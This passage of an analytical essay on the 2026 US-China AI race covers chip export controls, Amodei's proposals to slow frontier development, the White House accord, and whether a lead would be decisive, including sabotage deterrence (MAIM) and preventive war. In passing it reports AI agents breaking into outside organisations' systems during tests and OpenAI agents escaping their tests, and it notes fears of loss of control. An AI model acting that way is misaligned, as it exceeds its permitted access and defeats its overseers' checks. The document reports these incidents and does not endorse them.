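America could still use the same methods on a larger scale. Amodei has estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, if America put its whole 11-fold advantage in chips into larger training runs and China knew all the same methods, China would need about 21 months to match each American model, which is close to the lead realists want. In practice, several American companies split those chips and use many of them for experiments and serving customers. Faster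 progress in algorithms would also shorten the 21 months, because China could make up for its shortage of chips sooner.

Some methods work better at a large scale, which would help the country with more chips keep its lead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If the benefit grew by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a follower running 10^24 operations, a tenth of the leader's 10^25, would still improve its efficiency about 3.1 times. If China were that follower, a leaked method would keep most of its value there in this example.

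An advantage in chips has so far produced a smaller lead than some expected. *My bets on open models mid 2026*, a summary of an essay by Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, quotes him as finding it "surprising" that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more compute their makers had. The summary adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. In the essay itself, *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert says the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability, since companies need real revenue to keep investing.

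Anthropic says China has stayed close through rented chips, smuggling and distillation. The measures of late 2026 will test this explanation. If American laboratories and the Commerce Department close most of those routes and the next large Chinese models still launch two to six months behind, chips matter less than Anthropic believes. If the lag grows towards a year, its case will be much stronger.

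For now, chip controls look better suited to slowing China's research and limiting how many copies of a model it can run than to producing a two-year lead by themselves. If algorithms matter more than chips and spread easily, keeping the lead depends more on secrecy, but governments have done less to secure laboratories than to restrict chips.

### Whether controls speed up China's chip industry

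Nvidia's warning that export controls create customers for Huawei is part of a broader argument that the controls will eventually strengthen China. Huawei can spend the extra revenue on better chips, and programmers learn to write software for them. The Chinese government also has more reason to pay for new chip factories when it cannot count on imports.

A shortage of chips may also encourage better algorithms. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models about three or four times its size. A company with all the chips it wanted would have had less reason to look for such efficiency.

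Anthropic replies that China was trying to replace foreign chips years before the controls, through its Made in China 2025 programme and a national fund for the chip industry. Chinese chipmakers remain far behind despite enormous spending. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

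The earlier programmes show that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, but the controls could still have made it try harder. The forecast for Huawei better supports Anthropic's position, because if Huawei's share falls from 4 to 2 per cent, any extra effort will not have closed the gap by 2027. The forecast is weak evidence about the late 2030s, when even Amodei expects China to catch up. If AGI takes until the 2040s, the controls may have given America a few years' advantage while AI mattered less, and left it facing a self-sufficient rival when AGI arrives.

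Selling H200s is a compromise between these positions. It keeps some Chinese customers on American technology, and the conditions on the sales limit who can use the chips. But every chip sold adds to the computing power of Chinese laboratories when their own suppliers can provide very little. Anyone who expects AGI within five years has good reason to oppose the sales, while someone who expects it in twenty could reasonably support them.

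## Whether a leader would slow down: the pacing proposals of 2026

AGI realists promise that a country leading in AI can give up part of its lead to make AI safe. The first large test of this promise came in September 2026, when Amodei, whose company Anthropic had by then moved ahead of OpenAI, asked the industry to give up part of its lead for safety. By early December, Anthropic had delayed one training run by at least six weeks and six companies had promised the White House that they would hire safety auditors, but no agreement limited how fast AI could improve.

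### Amodei's reasons

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. Four days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

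Amodei gives two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, and he thinks its progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Over the same months, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

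Amodei still thinks the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own, let alone deceive anyone or carry out a serious cyberattack. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

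This is a good argument about alignment research, but some of the work needed for pacing did not have to wait for better models. Governments could have spent 2023 developing ways to check what AI companies do. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), an interview with two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, calls such tools essential and says the science behind them is only beginning.

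### The three steps

Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
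2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and had begun working with them by the end of November. The evaluators should make its promises easier to check, but their access does not guarantee that the public will learn much. Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence out of the October assessment. White also reports, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, that Anthropic decided not to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the British government's AI Security Institute for testing.

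### How much delay a lead can buy

In his essay, Amodei writes that any slowdown by the democracies alone must be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead, and Amodei expects those projects to take the alignment risks that American companies avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he writes, China could then "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. To protect the lead, he repeats Anthropic's requests on chips and distillation and also calls for better security at the laboratories.

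In December, America's lead in general ability was about three months, so American companies could delay their progress by a total of about three months before China drew level, however gradually they did it. If they worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept their old pace, China would draw level after six months. At four-fifths speed, it would take 15 months. In both cases, the American companies would then be three months behind where they would have been at full speed. Amodei says that a year or two would make a great difference, and three months is between an eighth and a quarter of that.

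In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is far more time than the American lead allows, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it had to.

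Avi Parrack (2026) of Forethought thinks the lead in months is the wrong thing to measure. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, he puts the American advantage over China in computing power at about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and he estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the advantage in computing power because researchers cannot run every experiment at once. By his reasoning, an American laboratory could match its counterpart's pace with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

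Parrack adds that America could use far more AI than China even if their models were equally good. If America had nine units of computing power and China had one, and each used half a unit for research, America would have 8.5 units left to run AI systems and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

The trouble with the argument about research speed is that American companies have had most of this advantage for years without pulling away, probably because Chinese companies copy some of what they learn. Parrack himself calls the lead illusory unless the laboratories can stop the copying, and he wants to use the time gained by pacing to improve their security. He also considers that China might pool its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

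*America First*, an essay on the politics of pacing, suggests that if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American advances, slower progress in America would slow them too, and America would keep its lead. Its author admits that this is speculation. Kimi K3.1 Pro is some evidence against it, because Moonshot released the model after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation.

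### Support from the industry

The heads of the main rival laboratories backed Amodei within days. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed more work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent evaluators but said companies also needed to spread the benefits of AI faster.

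Many of their employees had asked for something similar in July. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the American government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By mid-September it had nearly 1,400 signatures. The petition is for tools for slowing down, which someone could support without wanting to use them yet.

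Although the companies agreed on the word "pacing", Leicht points out that they had yet to decide whether it means a limit on what models can do, on how much computing power goes into development, or on how a company divides its resources between running current models and building new ones. These could have very different effects. If better algorithms bring most of the gains, as Kaplan says they have in recent years, a company could cut the computing power for its new models and still advance quickly.

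Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that held every company to the same pace would suit the leading company. That is a reason for a government to set the terms, and Amodei also wants a government to do so.

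### Washington and Beijing

Trump refused, arguing that a slowdown would let China catch up. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that he told journalists America was ahead of China in AI and said, "I want to keep it that way". Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Amodei predicted this difficulty in 2025, when he said that a close race makes safety laws harder to pass. He expected a longer lead to solve it. But Trump's reason would apply just as well to a two-year lead, because any slowdown shrinks a lead. A government gives up part of its lead only if it thinks the danger from AI justifies it, and in September Trump was calling that danger a hoax.

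Beijing also refused. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the Americans of "fearmongering", and Beijing said the calls for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook". Yet in the same week Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. Singer thinks the refusal reflects fear of American containment and could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

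Amodei's language may have made a refusal more likely. A freelance policy adviser argued in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that China would hardly negotiate after Amodei had called a Chinese lead a "grave danger". Anthropic also faces distrust in Chinese laboratories. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to take over his speciality within a year. He keeps working on it because other companies would continue if he stopped, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. American developers give much the same reason for continuing.

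The US and Chinese governments did agree on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set it up. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The document includes no details of the possible future "laws or regulations"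 it refers to. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

The accord had no dates at first. The task force that oversees it adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and on 3 December it agreed on deadlines with the companies:

- By 31 December 2026, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same.
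- Also by the end of the year, the companies are to publish a roadmap of technical safety controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026).
- By 31 January 2027, they must have minimum standards for their internal controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that they also set a January date for board reviews.

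Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. None of these deadlines concerns the speed of development. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor who found a dangerous model could not make the company stop training it. Still, auditors would be useful to any later agreement on speed, since somebody would have to check whether the companies kept to it.

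American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, so a promise by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to develop new models more slowly could look like a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Leicht notes that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Congress could grant an exemption, but in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for one a ruse. Hanley and Rao propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead.

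Each company can legally slow itself down and can let in evaluators without asking a competitor. This helps explain why nearly all the steps the laboratories had taken by December were ones each could take alone.

### What the companies delayed

In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law on frontier AI with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. He also announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a voluntary delay of six weeks or more that would let the company improve its security first, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

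Anthropic also adopted a speed limit. After finishing a new frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using the model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

About ten weeks separated Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from Fable 5.2, so a 14-day wait would be about a fifth of a recent cycle, and a 90-day wait would be longer than the full cycle. The real slowdown would be smaller than these fractions suggest, because the company's researchers could keep using the older model while they waited and would lose only the extra help the new one could have given them. The wait would matter most in an intelligence explosion, when each model is much better at research than the last.

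Six weeks is nearly half of the three-month lead over the best Chinese open-weight model, so it is a significant sacrifice by the standard of Amodei's own rule. Anthropic gives up even more relative to its American competitors, because they are closer. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

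OpenAI lost more time, but less willingly. In early September it delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, and at the end of the month it cancelled a release over safety concerns. Parrack also counts failed training runs and forced pauses, and estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months in total. He argues that a steadier pace might therefore slow America little or not at all, just as a runner who starts too fast can finish later. This is plausible for a company whose agents keep escaping from its tests. OpenAI's delays are also poor evidence that a leader will choose to give up time, because it stopped after things had already gone wrong.

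### Whether capability growth slowed

The leading companies kept releasing better models throughout the autumn. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The table gives Artificial Analysis's rankings from this and its other reports on the autumn's models.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Model | Overall rank when tested |
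|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users only | 1st |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1st |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 2nd |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd |

Carbon scored nine points more than the Google model before it, and only 12 days later Anthropic released the model that displaced Carbon. On the index Raschka used to compare open and closed models, the highest score among models on sale to the public rose by as much as 31 points between the start of September and 9 November.

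On this evidence, improvement in the models on sale had not slowed by early December. But this is only weak evidence of whether the companies had started to work more slowly, because developers had probably begun most of these models before Amodei published his essay, and the run that Anthropic postponed was not due to start until November. Any effect of that delay on what customers can buy will appear in 2027.

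A modest slowdown would also be hard to see at first. A company working at four-fifths of its former speed would need twelve and a half weeks for a model that used to take ten, and release dates vary by that much for ordinary commercial reasons. An observer would need about a year of releases, and a firm estimate of the trend before September, to tell the difference. Other data would show it sooner:

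- the date on which each model finished training, along with its score, so that a delayed release does not pass for slower development
- the share of computing power that each company spends on developing new models, which Parrack suggests capping
- the amount of research that AI does unaided, which OpenAI already estimates for its own agents and which should grow more slowly if pacing works as Amodei intends
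- the number of days each company waits before it puts a new model to work on the next one.

Only the companies have most of this information. Embedded evaluators could collect it and publish at least the trends without revealing how any model works. Until they do, the best test available to outsiders will be the release date of Anthropic's postponed model. If Anthropic releases it later than its recent pace would suggest, while OpenAI and Google keep to their own pace, Anthropic will have slowed down while the frontier continued to advance.

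## Whether a lead would be decisive, and how China would respond

AGI realists want the United States to stay ahead because they expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive advantage, meaning the ability to defeat or disarm any rival with acceptable losses. This is a problem for their plan, because the prospect of a decisive American lead would give China a reason to strike before the United States completes it. The United States would have less reason to take risks to stay ahead if a lead were not decisive, since it could then live with a Chinese one.

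Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a probability p that America will gain a decisive advantage if they do nothing, and that American domination would cost them D. An attack would cost them K, including retaliation, and would stop the American project with probability s. They gain by attacking if

s × p × D > K.

With D at 100 and s at 0.5, Beijing would accept losses of up to 40 from an attack if p is 0.8, but only up to 5 if p is 0.1. Any argument that raises p therefore gives Washington more reason to race and Beijing more reason to attack. Washington could still lower s by protecting its data centres, raise K by threatening retaliation, or lower D by convincing Beijing that it would use its power mildly.

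### Doubts about a decisive advantage

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of the claim, because a country that can still destroy its attacker's cities has not been disarmed. Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligence could find submarines and shoot down missiles. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disagrees in *One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution*, an essay in RAND's 2025 collection. According to Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Fearon argues that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

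The attacker would have to succeed almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If each warhead's survival is independent of the others, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one survives. The attacker would need about a 99.8 per cent chance against each warhead to have even odds of destroying them all. The defender could also add decoys or launchers, and use its own AI to hide the launchers. Independence is the weak assumption in this calculation, because a single cyberattack on the command system might disable every missile at once.

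Fearon also asks how anyone can define a superintelligence if, by assumption, people cannot conceive of it. Rendall and his colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, so a threat can be real before anyone understands it. They add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. The p in the inequality represents what Chinese leaders believe, so China might attack even if Fearon is right about the weapons.

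Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that new models could change the military balance quickly. His ChinAI article *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* came about two weeks after Anthropic published *2028*, which says a regime could put a new AI capability into military use "in weeks, not years". For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which are those used across many industries, and found that all of them spread slowly. Armies took decades to make full use of electricity, for example, and they gained most from better communications, transport and logistics rather than from spectacular weapons.

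Ding also disputes Anthropic's claim that China would adopt AI faster than America if their models were equally good. China has strong cloud-computing companies, but its businesses use cloud services at half the American rate. If he is right, near-parity in models is less dangerous for America than Anthropic fears, but a lead would also help America less than realists hope, because the American armed forces would need years to use it.

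Ding is less convincing about Anthropic's dates. Amodei first forecast the technology for 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's later paper is about 2028. Ding jokes that the technology is always "two years away from being two years away". That may be fair to older forecasts, but Amodei's original forecast could still have come true when Ding wrote.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect slow effects, though they think AI will keep improving quickly. In their view, the pace of these effects depends more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but no peacetime test can show whether a plan for invading an island would work.

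Lindsay makes a similar point about command. Machines can already gather data, predict and shoot, he writes, but people still have to decide what a war is for and what it is worth, just as they did in the Bronze Age. His argument does not depend on his doubts about AGI, because a government might refuse to leave such decisions even to a system that could make them well.

### Whether self-improving AI would be different

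The usual reply is that earlier technologies could neither improve nor install themselves. A factory owner who bought electric motors needed engineers to rearrange the building around them, and the engineers took years to learn how. Capable AI agents could plan such a rearrangement, write the software and train the staff, while other agents designed the next generation of AI.

Ding concedes that self-improvement could make AI spread faster than earlier technologies, but he doubts it because of an OpenAI experiment. Three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. Their main job became setting goals and checks for the AI agents, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work. Ding expects an army or a whole economy to find it much harder to change how people work.

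The experiment supports Ding about armies, but less so about AI laboratories. An intelligence explosion would need only a few companies to reorganise, and they adopt AI faster than anyone else. Ding's history is a better guide to the next stage, when a superintelligence has designed new weapons and somebody has to mass-produce them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research by Ding and Allan Dafoe on this stage. If military strength depends on having many important weapons, such as drones, slow progress in robotics would delay any decisive advantage.

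Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a small lead would be decisive. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability and suggest that a decisive advantage might require reaching level 30 while a competitor is at level 15. Whether a lead of a few months could grow that large depends on how sharply AI speeds up its own development.

Suppose AI capability rises one level a month and the leader is three months ahead. When its AI takes over the research, the leader speeds up to ten levels a month, while the follower continues at one level a month until its own AI can do the same. The leader would be 15 levels ahead after about 40 days and 30 levels ahead after three months. If automated research only doubled the leader's pace, the gap would never exceed six levels. These figures are invented, but they show how a three-month lead like America's in December 2026 could matter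 very little or a great deal.

Even with a sharp intelligence explosion, the leader might not keep its advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rival could steal the model or attack the data centre. They add that very fast progress makes loss of control more likely, and that a government that loses control of its AI has no advantage over anyone. The leader could go more slowly to stay in control, but the rival would then have more than 40 days to respond.

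### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to use that time. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could always strike back.

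Under MAIM, each state threatens to disable any rival project that might let its owner dominate the others. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, it could use three kinds of attack:

- covert sabotage
- open cyberattacks
- as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

A government that expects such a response has little reason to begin a bid for superintelligence. The arrangement would work like a pause without a treaty, and neither side would have to trust the other. Hendrycks and his co-authors think it would cost less and fail less often than other ways for states to protect themselves, including investing hugely in a race.

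Unlike nuclear retaliation, which can follow an attack, sabotage under MAIM has to come before the rival's project succeeds, so the saboteur has to notice the project in time. Progress in AI is hard to see from outside, as Kreps noted, and Rendall and his colleagues add that tests of AI's abilities are often inaccurate. Foreign agencies can watch a new data centre go up, but they cannot see a better algorithm running on chips that a company already owns.

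States would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on what they will not tolerate. Nuclear powers can recognise a missile launch, but they and treaty inspectors would struggle to tell a forbidden AI project from a commercial one. A state that attacks every project that might lead to superintelligence will be attacking ordinary businesses, but if it waits for clear evidence, it may act too late.

The threat deters only leaders who understand it. A president who thinks an AI takeover is a hoax may not expect another country to bomb a data centre to prevent American dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall a lesson of the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. President Kennedy reportedly said this, in coarser language, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace at the height of the crisis.

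The mildest forms of sabotage may not work either. Even in wars between states with strong hackers, few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target. A well-funded AI project could set thousands of AI agents to finding and fixing its security weaknesses. If hacking failed, a frightened rival would have only missiles left, and it might fire them at a data centre that was running an ordinary product.

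This is awkward for realists because the laboratory security they want would protect models from theft and also make covert sabotage harder. That would lower s in the inequality, which discourages an attack. But it would also take away China's least risky way to resist American dominance, leaving Beijing to choose between accepting it and starting a war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot tell whether MAIM or a race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war. They think deterrence could gain some time for safety research, but that better algorithms would eventually undermine both deterrence and a ban. They also mention a worry that states would train their best AI to outwit and overpower a foreign enemy, which could encourage the power-seeking that alignment researchers fear. MAIM is more useful as a warning about what a rival might do than as a plan to rely on, because one mistake about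 what the other side was building could start a war.

### Preventive war and Taiwan

States have gone to war to stop a rival from becoming too strong. Rendall and his colleagues doubt that AI would soon cause such a war. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and policymakers tend to dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine America or China attacking a nuclear-armed state over harmless-looking work in its data centres. But in 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and his colleagues think an attack would be most likely if one side could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

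Disbelief in superintelligence therefore makes war less likely, but it also makes leaders less careful about losing control of AI. Warnings that persuade governments superintelligence is near may lead them to take more precautions but also make them more afraid of each other.

Taiwan is the most obvious place for a conflict. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, and Beijing claims the island. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI with chips from Taiwan, it might take action there it would not otherwise have considered. He thinks uncertainty about who is ahead would be especially dangerous and could lead either side to consider attacking data centres.

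An attack on Taiwan that stopped TSMC's factories would cut off new chips but leave American data centres running, so it would do little to stop an intelligence explosion only weeks away. It would make more sense in a race lasting many years. Bombing the data centres could stop a project at once, but it would mean attacking American soil and risking nuclear retaliation.

American export controls may weaken one of China's reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan. As long as Chinese companies depend on chips from TSMC, a war would damage China's AI industry as well as America's. The more successfully Washington cuts off that supply, and the more chips China makes itself, the less China would lose. This effect is probably small, because China has much stronger reasons to avoid a war, including the damage to its trade and the risk of fighting the United States.

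Rendall and his colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for passing over this stage. He seems to assume that America can reach superintelligence without a preventive war, and then either frighten Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm China at an acceptable cost. They say this "could be a tall order". He also assumes that Washington will use its victory to set up a system of safety rules, but they find little sign that the Trump administration cares about alignment.

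### Three dangers of a race

War is one of three dangers that Rendall and his colleagues see in a race to superintelligence:

- **Losing.** China might win.
- **War.** A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker nuclear state might even let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Each side would also find it harder to judge the other's strength, so both might go to war expecting to win.
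- **Loss of control.** Competitors would have less time for alignment and would keep more of their research secret. The least cautious project could decide the outcome for everyone.

They recommend that countries share what they learn about alignment, since nobody gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A government can start this kind of sharing alone, without a treaty. But alignment methods also make AI more useful, so sharing some of them might help a competitor catch up.

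*Against racing to AGI* gives a more formal version of the argument. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, which it presents as how supporters of a race see the world. It then lowers the value of both countries racing, because of the extra danger, and the value of one country racing alone, because a lead may not be decisive.

| What the countries do | As supporters of a race see it | With the extra danger | With doubts about decisive advantage as well |
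|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

With the extra danger alone, each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Once the doubts about a decisive advantage are taken into account, a country no longer gains by racing if its rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

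Their numbers support this conclusion only weakly. A country that races loses nothing if its rival holds back, and it gets 1 instead of 0 if its rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race. That changes only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. If it were worth 2, perhaps because the rival might attack, a country should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too. The authors say that only the order of the numbers matters, and they admit that human extinction might be much worse than the table allows.

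Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a better argument about safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers can use each generation of AI for only half as long before a more dangerous one replaces it, so they will have done less safety work by the time they reach each new level of capability. This is a stronger objection to accelerationists than to Amodei, who wants to gain time by withholding chips from China. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing down a competitor as racing too, because it may convince the competitor that it has to race.

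### Whether China is racing

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, as concluding that the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2025 he found no support for the story in Chinese leaders' public statements or in China's spending. Rendall and his colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have private information and gain from a competitive policy.

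Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw other signs in 2025 that neither country was really racing. Governments were spending fairly little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many of the best models were open to anyone. A state that expected superintelligence to decide its survival would be unlikely to give its models away. Moonshot was still giving its models away in November 2026, though Anthropic says some Chinese laboratories now keep their best models closed.

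China's chip purchases also suggest that Beijing is preparing for a race that lasts more than two years. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington allows them to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He explained that China was trying to build its own chip industry, in which it was "probably many years behind". A government that expected the race to end within two years would want every good chip it could get. But Bessent was defending his own government's export policy, and until November Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad.

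Some evidence points the other way, though Rendall and his colleagues mention it only in a footnote. In October 2025 NBC News reported that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says both countries are investing heavily in their AI companies and that Xi has made clear he wants China to lead the world in AI. Liu Shengyu's reasons for continuing his work at DeepSeek also suggest that some Chinese researchers feel they are in a race.

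Most of this evidence is consistent with China competing hard in AI without having decided to be the first to build superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that China had no such national project when he wrote. That is only partly reassuring, because a Chinese company could build superintelligence without a plan from Beijing, just by keeping up with its American competitors for commercial reasons.

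The danger of war also depends on whether Chinese leaders expect superintelligence to be decisive. If they don't, and so aren't racing, they have little reason to attack an American project. If Americans persuade them that it will be decisive, they may start racing and consider sabotage too. This is why Triolo calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### The talks of autumn 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold talks on AI. In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent would lead the first official talks on AI alone since Trump returned to office. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." But eight days later, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that he was willing to discuss dangers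 both countries face.

According to the Center for American Progress, Washington wanted to talk with China about monitoring cyberattacks by AI and keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It also floated the idea that American and Chinese laboratories should police themselves and share information. A post by China's state broadcaster set the conditions that the talks separate real security threats from mere technological competition and that any rules bind American companies too.

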